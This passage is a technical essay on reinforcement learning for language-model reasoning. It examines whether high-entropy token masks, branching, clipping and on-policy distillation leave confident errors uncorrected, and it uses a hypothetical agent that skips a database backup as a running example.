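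Dynamic sampling discards the database prompt on about 85% of visits. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that this biases training towards problems of medium difficulty, and allocates more rollouts to harder prompts instead. The bias is real, but discarding prompts is only part of the cause. *DAPO* has no KL penalty, so a discarded group would have contributed nothing even if it had stayed in the batch. Plain GRPO has the same bias, because its all-wrong groups also have zero advantages. Extra rollouts address the underlying shortage of correct responses, but if the model makes an error with 99% confidence, it would need about 300 rollouts to reliably produce a correct one.

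When developers combine dynamic sampling with a high-entropy mask, as Wang and colleagues did in the work that introduced the mask, both can remove updates for the same prompt. Dynamic sampling keeps the database prompt on 15% of visits, and on those visits the mask removes the update at the token where the rollouts differ.

### How common uniform groups are

Zero-variance groups are common in ordinary training. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, examined the logs of a standard GRPO run on MATH, a collection of competition problems, with eight rollouts per group. Such groups occurred in 58.77% of 16,882 training steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in the run, and more than half of all tokens belonged to these groups during the middle and late stages.

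The count includes groups whose responses were all right as well as groups whose responses were all wrong, so it doesn't measure confident error. Much of the rise could come from problems the model had learned to solve. The figure is better evidence of how much text receives no reward-driven update than of how many mistakes training misses.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model only on 190 MATH problems that it had either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. The advantages vanished, so the KL penalty dominated the update. Failing all 512 attempts does not prove that the model cannot solve a problem, because that result is consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.6%.

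The study also shows that a rare success can be harmful. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on problems that the model had failed in all eight initial attempts. The model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks was then 35.4, compared with 46.7 after training on the full dataset and 36.1 before any training. On one of the hard problems, the smaller model wrote only a final answer, which happened to be right. After 58 steps on that single problem, its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65% to 48%. When only one rollout in a group succeeds, its large advantage reinforces everything in it, even if the answer was a lucky guess.

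### Learning when every attempt earns nothing

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, looked for ways to train a model when every sampled response fails. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that at the start could never find the required path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. They tried a variant of GRPO and three methods that seemed better suited to the problem. The first estimates the value of each reasoning step from extra rollouts, the second scores steps by how much they help another model, and the third rewards getting at least one right answer in several attempts.

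All four methods ended with no successes. Estimating the value of a step requires at least one continuation from it to succeed, and none did. A stronger second model provided a signal at about half of the steps, but the trained model often began repeating itself. All four methods worked on a small graph that the model could already solve about 20% of the time.

Adding easier examples solved the problem without any change to the algorithm. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the large graphs too. Very easy graphs did not help. With two-branch graphs in the mixture, the model often explored only two branches and then stopped. Including all the available difficulties also worked, so developers don't have to guess which one will help.

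The result comes from one artificial task and one small model, and the initial failures came from a missing skill. A habit such as skipping backups might behave differently. Still, the result shows that training on one set of prompts can correct failures on another set that provides no training signal of its own. For the database agent, the equivalent would be training on tasks in which it already sometimes makes a backup.

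### Branching only at uncertain steps

Entropy can also determine which alternatives the model samples. Several training methods pause at selected points in a response and generate multiple continuations from there, instead of generating every rollout from the beginning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds that the few methods that build such search trees during training all branch at tokens with high uncertainty.

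For agents, Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, split a budget of rollouts between complete attempts and branches. After each result from a tool, such as a web search, the algorithm measures the entropy of the next few tokens and subtracts the entropy at the start of the rollout. If $\Delta H_t$ is the normalised difference, it computes

$$P_t=\alpha+\beta\,\Delta H_t$$

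and branches if $P_t$ exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it continues along the single path. The rule follows from an observation that entropy rises sharply in the 10 to 50 tokens after a tool result. Dong and colleagues report better results than standard methods with half as many tool calls.

The database agent's entropy is low when it writes `upgrade`, so the algorithm would not branch there. Suppose eight of its 16 rollouts start from the beginning and the other eight branch off later, when the agent reads the upgrade's log and is unsure how to respond. All eight branches inherit an upgrade made without a backup. Only the other eight rollouts can choose `backup`, so the probability that at least one does falls from 15% to 8%. If the branches started before the `upgrade` command, each would make the choice again and the probability would stay at 15%. The size of the loss therefore depends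 on where the agent is uncertain, and the rollouts that start from the beginning keep the probability above zero.

Branching also affects how training assigns credit. *TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of a step as the fraction of its continuations that end in a right answer. A step's local advantage is its value minus the value of the step before it. If every continuation goes through `upgrade`, the value is the same before and after that command, so its local advantage is zero. A second term compares the step with the average for the whole prompt, but this too is zero if all the attempts fail. Even so, with the same amount of generation as independent sampling, the method raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average over six benchmarks from 41.6 to 44.5.

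*TreeRL* is less likely to overlook rare successes than its description suggests. Hou and colleagues call their selection score entropy, but their formula is $-\log p$ of the token that the model actually wrote. The token `upgrade` would score 0.01 and `backup` 4.6. If one rollout happened to make the backup, the algorithm would probably branch at that point, and most of the new branches would write `upgrade`. Training could then compare the two commands directly.

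Confident, low-entropy steps are poor places to branch because the branches are mostly near-duplicates, as *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. Its method branches at the agent steps with the highest entropy. Two continuations from the database agent's decisive step would both write `upgrade` 98% of the time. To get a useful comparison, the algorithm would have to force the unlikely command instead of sampling again.

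Measurements of tool choices suggest that many errors occur at low-entropy steps, where entropy-guided methods don't branch. *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy to guide a search when the model is used, without training it. A 7-billion-parameter model chose among 1,000 simulated shopping tools. Its error rate rose with entropy, from 51% in the lowest of five ranges to more than 90% in the highest two, but so many choices fell in the lowest range that it contained 184 of the 349 errors. That count probably overstates confident mistakes, because the range was wide and some choices counted as errors were equivalent to the reference tool.

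A method for learning from all-wrong groups can even preserve a confident error. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) takes the failed rollouts for a hard problem, finds the partial solution with the lowest average entropy, and has the model continue from there. Training updates only the new continuation. If the kept part included the database agent's wrong command, every new attempt would begin with that command and no update would apply to it. *ExTra* reports that partial solutions with lower entropy were more likely to lead to a right answer, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23. Used alone, the technique raised average accuracy by 0.9 points but lowered the share of problems solved within 16 attempts by 1.2 points.

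### Whether other prompts can correct the error

The best reply to these concerns is that a prompt does not need its own signal, because all prompts update the same weights. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) provides strong evidence for this from a setting that seems worse than a zero-variance group. It studies majority-vote training, which rewards whichever answer is most common among a model's own attempts, even when that answer is wrong.

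Researchers recorded the gradient of every response from five models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and calculated the update that each reward would produce from the same responses. In batches of 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output, and the other prompts' gradients accounted for the rest. In the main model's first training batch, the majority answer was wrong for 76 prompts, yet the combined update made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

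The errors cancelled because they were mostly specific to individual prompts. After a correction for sampling noise, the cosine between the majority-vote update and the update from true answers was about 1, so the two pointed in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues then deliberately corrupted the true rewards. When they flipped 20% of the rewards at random, the cosine was 1.01. When they flipped the same share by one rule for all prompts, choosing the longest right responses and the shortest wrong ones, it fell to 0.29. When they flipped 31% by that rule, the update pointed slightly away from the right direction.

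Of 134 difficult test problems, 66 initially had a wrong majority answer. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, 13 of those 66 had a correct one, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce. Across all 500 test problems, training on true answers raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 74.7% to 84.5%, while majority-vote training raised it only to 77.2%.

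The study is weaker evidence about very confident errors. A majority answer can win with a modest share of the votes, so the model often gives a wrong majority answer far less than 99% of the time. The gradient comparisons also exclude every group whose true rewards are all the same, which removed 92 of 256 prompts for the main model. The test problems that the model got right only after training could include some near-certain mistakes, but Wilson and colleagues do not break them down by confidence. They trained only one model, in short runs, and it was from the Qwen family, which can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

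They expect true rewards to matter most for errors that recur across many prompts, such as widespread misconceptions. Skipping backups could be an error of this kind. With an accurate checker, groups in which every response fails would not push the model in the wrong direction, as a shared labelling error does, but they would not correct the habit either. Correction would then depend on whether the habit is weaker in some tasks. If the agent makes a backup 20% of the time in one kind of upgrade, groups for that upgrade will contain successes, and the resulting updates may carry over to other tasks. If it skips the backup 99.9% of the time in every task, hardly any prompt will produce a success to learn from. A high-entropy mask would limit correction further, since even a 20% chance of making the backup gives a token entropy of only 0.50, below the threshold of 0.672. Wilson and colleagues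 updated every token, so their experiments do not test how much correction would still transfer between prompts under such a mask.

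## What happened when models were trained only on their uncertain tokens

In 2025 Wang and colleagues trained several models only on their high-entropy (uncertain) tokens and compared them with models trained on every token. The models trained only on uncertain tokens scored as well or better on mathematics. This is the main evidence that developers can leave confident tokens out of the update without making the model worse. Later tests on smaller models were less favourable, and average scores are a poor measure of confident errors.

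### The top-20% experiments

Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems using the DAPO recipe. Each batch held 512 prompts, split into 16 groups of 32 with one update per group. The masked runs differed only in ignoring the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy. They evaluated the models on six mathematics benchmarks, sampling 16 answers per question.

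| Model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% | Average of six, all tokens | Average of six, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 33.33 | 34.58 | 25.42 | 26.25 | 53.71 | 54.23 |
| 14B | 45.21 | 50.42 | 38.13 | 42.92 | 61.40 | 64.39 |
| 32B | 55.83 | 63.54 | 45.63 | 56.67 | 66.59 | 70.69 |

The benefit grew with model size, from almost nothing at 8B to 11 points on AIME 2025 at 32B. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and the 32B gain corresponds to a rise from 219 to 272 correct answers out of 480. On MATH500, where the 32B model already scored 94%, the mask added half a point.

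Training the 8B model on only the lowest-entropy 80% of tokens gave much worse results. Keeping the highest-entropy 10% or 50% instead of 20% made little difference at 8B. For the larger models, 10% was slightly worse than 20%, and using all tokens was clearly worse. The masked 32B model also did better on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, although it was trained only on mathematics. The mask also helped Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, but scores were so low that Wang and colleagues consider this result less convincing.

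Lv and colleagues later compared the same mask with all-token DAPO, using models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and commonsense questions. The masked model scored higher in two of the six comparisons and lower in four, and the gap was never much more than one point. At these sizes, the mask seems to make little difference to average scores.

### How a higher average can leave errors in place

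The AIME 2025 scores are compatible with many errors that neither kind of training corrected. If the 32B model got ten of the 30 problems wrong in all 16 attempts, with or without the mask, a rise from 68% to 85% on the other 20 would produce the reported scores. The scores would look the same if the mask had helped remove many confident errors, because Wang and colleagues report averages, not changes on individual problems.

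A direct test would list the model's confident errors before training. Researchers could find tokens to which the model gives at least 99% probability, force an alternative at each, and check whether the continuations succeed more often. They would then train two copies of the model, one with the mask and one without, and count how many of the listed errors each copy still makes. The main results of all the training comparisons discussed here are average scores, which don't show how many confident errors remain.

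Mathematics is also a forgiving test, because a model can recover from a confident wrong step by checking it later. The masked models wrote longer answers, and at 14B the average response on AIME 2025 grew from 7,057 tokens to 12,060. When Wang and colleagues raised the maximum response length for the masked 32B model and trained it further, its AIME 2024 score rose from 63.5 to 68.1. The database agent can't recover this way, because later reasoning can't undo an upgrade it has already run without a backup. Training the uncertain tokens may therefore make up for confident errors better in mathematics than in work with irreversible steps.

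### Why the mask might help

Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to exploration. Average entropy during training stayed highest when they trained on about the most uncertain 20% of tokens. It was lower with 10%, 50% or 100%, and much lower when they trained only on the least uncertain 80%. A model with higher entropy tries more varied solutions, so it has more chances to find one that works. The researchers suspect that the 8B model was too small to benefit from the added exploration.

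The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is that entropy and scores rose together. Response length also rose, and longer reasoning could account for part of the gain. More exploration of this kind would also do little to help the database agent, because average entropy comes almost entirely from the uncertain tokens and can rise while the probability of `backup` stays at 1%.

Another of their experiments shows why developers don't encourage exploration at every token. After training Qwen3-8B, they set separate temperatures for tokens above and below an entropy of 0.672. Raising the temperature worked much better at the uncertain tokens than at the confident ones, where it could turn the output into nonsense. For the database agent, a temperature of 2 would raise the probability of `backup` from 1% to 9%, making the error far easier to correct. But it would also make mistakes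 more likely at thousands of confident tokens that were right.

The mask may also help by preventing updates that penalize correct steps or reward wrong ones. Yu and colleagues sampled solutions to 500 problems from a GRPO-trained model and had another language model judge each step without seeing whether the final answer was right. In the wrong solutions, 51.5% of the steps were correct, but GRPO would penalize them. In the right solutions, 6.6% of the steps were wrong, but GRPO would reward them. The mask blocks both kinds of update wherever the model is confident.

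### Entropy at confident tokens hardly changed

Wang and colleagues also measured how entropy changed during training. They took responses from a trained 14B model and calculated the entropy at each position under earlier versions of the model. After 1,360 training steps, 86.67% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy had also been in the top fifth for the base model. Entropy changed most for tokens that started with high entropy and stayed within a narrow range for confident tokens.

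Entropy stays the same if the database agent's 99% and 1% probabilities trade places, so stable entropy is consistent with confident errors surviving training or being completely reversed by it. It is therefore poor evidence that ordinary training leaves confident tokens alone and that a mask removes hardly anything.

If 13.33% of the top fifth fall outside the overlap, then about 2.7% of all positions moved from below the threshold to above it. In a 12,000-token response, that is about 320 positions that a mask would exclude at the start of training but include at the end.

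These measurements cannot show whether parameter sharing changes masked tokens, because they seem to come from an ordinary run that updated every token. The best evidence is still the experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which updates at improbable tokens changed the confident tokens more than updating those tokens directly did. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) provide indirect support in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*. They froze a base model, added trainable weights amounting to less than 0.5% of the model, and trained only those weights, on 100 problems, to imitate a version trained with reinforcement learning. The result matched that version's accuracy. So few weights can hardly adjust each token separately, so a change that helps at one token probably affects many others. Neither experiment shows that these side effects tend to correct mistakes.

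Another result from Yang and colleagues suggests that the side effects of an update can need repair. One of their methods, *Lopti*, first updates the tokens with a probability of at most 50% and then updates the rest, so the second stage can undo harm the first did to confident tokens. The method beat plain GRPO in this order. It did much worse in the reverse order, and training collapsed after the fourth pass through the data. Training with a high-entropy mask has no second stage to repair such harm.

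### Advice in the opposite direction

Yang and colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson from their experiments. They argue that improbable tokens have such large gradients that they drown out the useful updates at confident ones. Besides *Lopti*, they tried a simple reweighting of the advantage:

$$A' = \left[\alpha\,p + (1-\alpha)\right]A$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the token it wrote. With $\alpha=0.3$, a token with probability near 1 keeps its full advantage, and one with probability near 0 keeps 70%.

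On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, reweighting improved a 3-billion-parameter model's performance by 35.9% over plain GRPO, and both methods together improved it by 46.2%. The gains were largest on the hardest puzzles, where successes are rare. In mathematics, reweighting raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 39.0 to 40.0 on one training set and from 39.8 to 41.1 on another. When Yang and colleagues masked the high-probability tokens, performance fell significantly, which conflicts with Wang and colleagues' results.

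The two approaches are less opposed on confident errors, because both weaken the correction. Wang and colleagues select tokens by the entropy at their position, while Yang and colleagues weight each drawn token by its probability. When the database agent writes `backup`, the entropy mask discards the update, whereas reweighting with $\alpha=0.3$ keeps 70% of it. Almost all of the direct correction comes from these rare draws, so reweighting would slow it by a little under a third. With $\alpha=0.1$, the setting that Yang and colleagues used for mathematics, the correction would slow by about a tenth.

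### How repeated updates change which tokens dominate

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) attributes the conflict to a difference in training settings. Yang and colleagues made two updates for each batch of rollouts, while Wang and colleagues made 16. With each update, the model drifts further from the version that generated the rollouts. The ratio $\rho$ of a token's current probability to its probability under that version measures this drift.

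GRPO and DAPO limit the drift by clipping. With DAPO's usual settings, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing once its ratio exceeds 1.28, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. These limits affect rare tokens much more than confident ones. If a small update changes the logits by $\Delta z_j$, the ratio for the written token $c$ changes by about

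$$\rho-1\;\approx\;\Delta z_c-\sum_j p_j\,\Delta z_j\;=\;(1-p_c)\left(\Delta z_c-\sum_{j\neq c}\frac{p_j}{1-p_c}\,\Delta z_j\right)$$

Because of the factor $1-p_c$, the variance of the ratio should grow roughly as $(1-p_c)^2$, and measurements in a real model gave an exponent of 1.90. When logits change by similar amounts, the ratio of a 1% token varies 99 times as much as that of a 99% token. A token whose probability starts above 78% can never reach the ratio's upper limit, because its probability would have to exceed 1.

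The study attributes the difference between the two results to the number of updates per batch. With only two updates, few tokens reach the clipping limits, so rare tokens dominate and damping them makes training steadier. With 16, clipping already removes many of the rare tokens. The uncertain tokens that remain are more stable, so training on them alone works better.

Clipping can also weaken the correction of a confident error even without a mask. Suppose the database rollouts come late in the batch, and updates from other prompts have already raised the probability of `backup` from 1% to 1.3%. The ratio is then 1.3, above the limit, so the successful rollout cannot raise that probability any further in that batch. To reduce this problem, the study proposes wider limits for groups of tokens whose ratios vary more. With 16 updates, this raised the mathematics average from 36.0 to 38.7.

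The study also reran the competing methods with both numbers of updates. The tasks were Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle; HiTab, a set of questions about tables; and mathematics. The last column combines Yang and colleagues' two methods, although they recommend using only one at a time for mathematics.

| Task and model | Updates per batch | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy | Bottom 80% by entropy | Rare tokens damped |
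|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 3B | 2 | 73.27 | 70.58 | 61.81 | 65.82 |
| Countdown, 3B | 16 | 74.38 | 73.76 | 74.04 | 57.41 |
| HiTab, 3B | 2 | 44.33 | 45.00 | 43.17 | 45.50 |
| HiTab, 3B | 16 | 44.00 | 43.50 | 43.00 | 43.33 |
| HiTab, 7B | 2 | 68.42 | 64.33 | 67.00 | 68.92 |
| HiTab, 7B | 16 | 65.75 | 61.83 | 65.08 | 66.58 |
| Mathematics, 7B | 2 | 38.70 | 35.41 | 35.62 | 33.42 |
| Mathematics, 7B | 16 | 35.97 | 35.02 | 30.11 | 26.47 |

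These results support only part of the reconciliation. Going from 2 to 16 updates hurt the damping method more than the mask in three of the four settings, as the theory predicts. But training on all tokens beat the mask in seven of the eight comparisons, including all four with 16 updates. The number of updates therefore doesn't explain why the mask worked so well for Wang and colleagues. Model size might explain it, since they saw large gains only with 14B and 32B models.

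### Confident tokens carry a useful signal

The bottom 80% of tokens did at least as well as the top 20% in half of these comparisons. In mathematics with two updates, training on either set roughly doubled the untrained model's score of 16.75. Lv and colleagues got a similar result with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its average score rose from 13.0 to 41.1 with all tokens, to 40.0 with the top 20% and to 35.8 with the bottom 80%. Training only on the tokens that the mask discards therefore produced about four fifths of the improvement from training on all tokens.

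Much of this could come from decisions that were only fairly confident. The bottom 80% can include choices as close as 70:30, which have large gradients, as well as choices like the database agent's 99:1. Still, the results show that the discarded tokens contain something worth learning.

Lv and colleagues suggest ranking tokens by an estimate of how much each would change the model. Their score is the token's entropy multiplied by the size of its advantage, with an adjustment for clipping. If one of 16 database rollouts makes the backup, its advantage is 3.87 and `backup` scores $0.056\times3.87=0.22$. A token with an entropy of 0.672 in one of the failed rollouts scores $0.672\times0.26=0.17$. `backup` in the rare success therefore ranks above many uncertain tokens from the failures, but `upgrade` in those failures scores only 0.015.

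Whether `backup` is in the top 20% depends on the rest of the batch. In a group split evenly between successes and failures, every advantage has size 1, so any token with an entropy above 0.22 ranks higher than `backup`. The score also underestimates `backup`, whose gradient is far larger than its entropy suggests. In the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, selecting the top 20% by this score gave an average of 41.6, compared with 40.0 for entropy alone.

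### Where ordinary training changes a model

Several studies have compared models before and after ordinary reinforcement learning to find the tokens where their choices differ. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ with their average $m$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m)$$

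The divergence runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 0.693 for completely different ones. Unlike a change in entropy, it can detect a reversed decision. If the database agent went from 99% `upgrade` to 99% `backup`, the divergence would be 0.64.

In text written by a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, divergence from the base model was near zero at more than 83% of positions. For a model trained with a more restrictive GRPO recipe, it was near zero at more than 98%. Most of these positions had low entropy. But under DAPO, the positions with a divergence above 0.1 included both uncertain and confident ones, so ordinary training did override some confident predictions. Under the GRPO recipe, the changes were mostly at uncertain positions.

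The clipping limit was one reason for the difference. In a 7-billion-parameter model, an upper limit of 1.28 led to more changes at confident positions than a limit of 1.2. A higher limit lets a rare token gain more probability before clipping stops the increase.

Among the strongly changed positions under DAPO, about 5% of the trained model's first choices had a probability below 1% in the base model. The database agent needs this kind of change, but it is rare. Fewer than 17% of all positions changed noticeably, so such changes occurred at fewer than 1% of all positions. Meng and colleagues think these changes may still matter for reasoning, but they did not test whether the changes corrected mistakes. The DAPO model also had no mask, so the comparison shows what ordinary training can do at confident tokens, not what a mask would prevent.

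They also tested how much the changed tokens matter by letting one model write and inserting the other's choice wherever the two diverged strongly. Inserting about 280 DAPO tokens per response, or 7.8% of the tokens, raised the base model's AIME 2024 score from 8% to more than 44%, matching the DAPO model. Inserting about 173 base-model tokens lowered the DAPO model's score to 8%. Because they chose positions by divergence, the insertions included both confident and uncertain positions, and the scores don't separate their effects.

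Akgül and colleagues made four comparisons between a base model and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning, using three base models in all. Each model always wrote its most probable token. The two models' choices differed at 1% to 4% of positions, where the average entropy was 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere. When the researchers replaced the base model's token with the trained model's at every such position, the base model's accuracy matched the trained model's exactly. This follows almost by definition, because if both models always write their most probable token, correcting every disagreement reproduces the trained model's text.

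In a second, more informative version of the test, Akgül and colleagues used the trained model's choice only where the base model's entropy was above 1.2. This matched the trained model's performance on one pair and came close on another. On the remaining two, it improved on the base model but still fell short of the trained model. Some of the useful changes were therefore at positions with lower entropy. Those changes did not necessarily correct confident errors, since an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of only 0.693.

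Yu and colleagues took a trained model's correct solutions to 2,460 problems and replaced 5% of the tokens with random alternatives. Accuracy fell more than 3.5 times as much when they replaced the most uncertain tokens as when they replaced the most confident ones. The experiment shows that uncertain tokens matter more in correct solutions. It couldn't measure how much confident mistakes contribute to wrong answers, because it excluded every problem the model got wrong.

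### A method that protects confident choices

Akgül and colleagues turned their findings into a training method called ReasonMaxxer. It samples rollouts from the base model once, then raises the probability of uncertain tokens in the successful rollouts and lowers it in the failed ones. At every other position, it penalizes any departure from the base model's probabilities. This penalty prevents the drift in confident tokens that a mask allows as a side effect of other updates, so it would keep the database agent's probability of `upgrade` close to 99%.

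The method used 50 problems and cost between $4 and $25 per model. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 44.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.9% and 43.6% for two versions trained by full reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 47.2%, compared with 41.0% and 48.5% for the full reinforcement learning versions.

This result favors selective updates because it suggests that most of the gain in mathematics comes from uncertain decisions. It also shows that average scores are a poor measure of confident errors, since a method designed to preserve the base model's confident choices, right or wrong, can score as well as methods that are free to change them.

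### Tokens where a model must abandon what it learned

The tokens where a model is likely to go wrong are not always the ones where it is uncertain. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025), Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud studied critical tokens in arithmetic, where a model has to depart from its pretraining to get the right result. They proposed changing the KL penalty to encourage exploration at these tokens. Wang and colleagues consider critical tokens closely related to their own high-entropy tokens. But if pretraining has led a model to assign high probability to the wrong digit, the critical token has low entropy and the mask excludes it. A weaker KL penalty makes it easier for the model to move away from that digit, but the model still has to sample a different one.

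In supervised fine-tuning, the training example supplies the token. If the example contains `backup`, to which the database agent gives a 1% probability, training pushes the agent strongly towards that token every time the example comes up. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls such cases confident conflicts, where entropy is low and the model also gives a low probability to the token in the data. It treats them as a primary source of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages existing abilities, and gives these conflicts less weight.

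The best reason to leave confident tokens alone is that one mistaken example should not override something the model has learned correctly. When an example conflicts with a confident prediction, the conflict often involves a specific name or noise in the data. But the same rule also prevents the model from learning when the example is right and the model is wrong. The argument is also weaker for reinforcement learning with a reliable checker, because the unlikely token comes from the model itself, in a rollout that passed the checker. That token is less likely to be noise, though it could still be a lucky guess. Distinguishing correct knowledge from a confident mistake requires outside information, such as the token a stronger model would choose at the same position.

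## What a teacher model reveals about the discarded tokens

If the database agent gives `upgrade` a probability of 99% and a stronger model reading the same text gives it 5%, the agent's choice is suspect. On-policy distillation trains a model on such comparisons. Experiments with this method have tested whether confident tokens contain mistakes worth correcting.

### How on-policy distillation works

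The model in training, the student, writes a response. The teacher, usually a larger model, computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in that response, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares ordinary reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach and learning only who won, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade every move.

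The usual measure of disagreement at a position is the reverse KL divergence. With student probabilities $p_j$ and teacher probabilities $q_j$, it is

$$\delta=\sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

Suppose the teacher gives `backup` 95% and `upgrade` 5%. Then

$$\delta=0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.05}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.95}\approx2.91$$

If the teacher had the same probabilities as the agent, $\delta$ would be zero. The agent's entropy is 0.056 in both cases, so entropy can't distinguish a confident choice to which the teacher also gives high probability from one to which it gives low probability, but divergence can.

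This signal doesn't depend on a rare success, because the teacher's probabilities differ from the agent's at `upgrade` even when all 16 rollouts skip the backup. Differentiating $\delta$ gives a push of $0.01\times(2.91+4.55)\approx0.075$ on the logit of `backup`, whichever token the agent writes. Reinforcement learning with a mean baseline gave an average push of only 0.0099.

### Four kinds of token

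Xu and colleagues sort tokens into four quadrants according to the student's entropy and the teacher's disagreement.

| Student | Teacher | Share of tokens | What training can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | Disagrees | 40–52%, including the row below | Correct errors, strengthen fragile knowledge |
| Uncertain | Agrees | Included above | Make the student surer of a good choice |
| Confident | Disagrees | 3–15% | Correct confident mistakes |
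| Confident | Agrees | 40–47% | Almost nothing |

The database agent's `upgrade` is in the third row. A high-entropy mask discards it along with the much larger group of confident tokens that the teacher approves. A mask that keeps only 20% of tokens also discards many tokens from the uncertain rows.

The proposition that entropy-only scores give almost no weight to confident errors nearly follows from the definitions, because such scores are small whenever entropy is low. It also requires the score to rise gradually or have a threshold well above zero. A score that jumped to 1 at the smallest positive entropy would meet the stated conditions and still give `upgrade` full weight. The proposition identifies which tokens the mask neglects, but only experiments can show whether training on them helps.

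A second result explains why their small gradients might still matter. Let $\phi$ measure how well a token's average gradient lines up with the direction that improves the whole model, and let $M$ be the gradient's average squared length. Ignoring interactions between tokens, Xu and colleagues find that the best weight is proportional to $\phi/M$ and the resulting improvement is proportional to $\phi^2/M$. If a gradient shrinks tenfold without changing direction, the best weight grows tenfold and the possible improvement stays the same. A small gradient therefore doesn't prove that training on a token would help little, although interactions between tokens could make such a large weight harmful.

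### Training only on confident disagreements

Xu and colleagues tested this with three pairs of models on mathematics. To find confident disagreements, they ranked tokens by the forward KL divergence multiplied by $1-\hat h$, where $\hat h$ is the student's entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within the batch. Forward KL weights each candidate token by the teacher's probability, so it rises sharply when the student gives very little probability to the teacher's choice. Training still used reverse KL.

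The results below are for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The combined score in the last two rows counts both uncertainty and disagreement.

| Tokens used for training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.7 | 21.9 | 19.4 |
| 50%, favouring high entropy | 78.6 | 23.8 | 20.7 |
| 20%, favouring high entropy | 74.1 | 22.5 | 21.5 |
| 10%, favouring high entropy | 70.8 | 21.1 | 19.2 |
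| 10%, largest disagreement | 74.3 | 19.2 | 15.3 |
| 10%, confident disagreement | 76.1 | 21.5 | 17.1 |
| 50%, combined score | 79.1 | 25.7 | 21.9 |
| 20%, combined score | 77.6 | 24.5 | 23.2 |

Training on a tenth of the tokens, chosen for confident disagreement, came within 0.6 points of training on all tokens on two of the three benchmarks. It also beat training on a tenth chosen for disagreement alone by about two points on each, so the preference for confident tokens helped.

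These scores are hard to convert into a share of the improvement, because Xu and colleagues don't report the student's score before training. But a student trained on the half of tokens with the lowest combined scores reached 72.3 on MATH-500, so 76.1 is well above the result of a poor selection.

The evidence from the other models was weaker. An 8-billion-parameter Llama student scored 70.4 on MATH-500 when trained on a tenth of tokens chosen for confident disagreement, compared with 72.5 for a tenth chosen by entropy and 71.0 for all tokens. On AIME 2025, it scored 4.1 with the confident disagreements and 9.3 with the entropy selection. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student scored about 54 or 55 on MATH-500 with any of these selections.

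Training on confident disagreements worked best in planning, the task most like the database agent's. The 1.7-billion-parameter student had to produce travel plans that met personal requirements such as budgets and dietary limits. With a 14-billion-parameter teacher, training on a fifth of the tokens, selected for confident disagreement, scored 12.6, compared with 11.7 for all tokens and 11.6 for a fifth selected by entropy. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher, the corresponding scores were 13.6, 12.8 and 12.7. Xu and colleagues suggest that one confident mistake, such as booking a closed venue, can ruin an entire plan. This explanation fits the results, but the differences are only about one point, and the student still failed most of the requirements.

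The selections also include tokens other than confident disagreements. If 3–15% of tokens fall in the confident-disagreement quadrant, at least a quarter of a 20% selection must come from outside it. At 3%, even a 10% selection would be mostly other tokens. The ranking puts the strongest confident disagreements first, but the scores reflect the whole selection.

### Combining uncertainty and disagreement

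To avoid choosing between the two criteria, Xu and colleagues also rescale the divergence to a value $\hat\delta$ between 0 and 1 and compute

$$s=\hat h+\hat\delta-\hat h\,\hat\delta=1-(1-\hat h)(1-\hat\delta)$$

The score is high if either value is high. Suppose that, in the database agent's batch, entropy runs from 0 to 2 and divergence from 0 to 5. Then `upgrade` has $\hat h=0.056/2=0.028$ and $\hat\delta=2.91/5=0.582$, so

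$$s=1-0.972\times0.418\approx0.59$$

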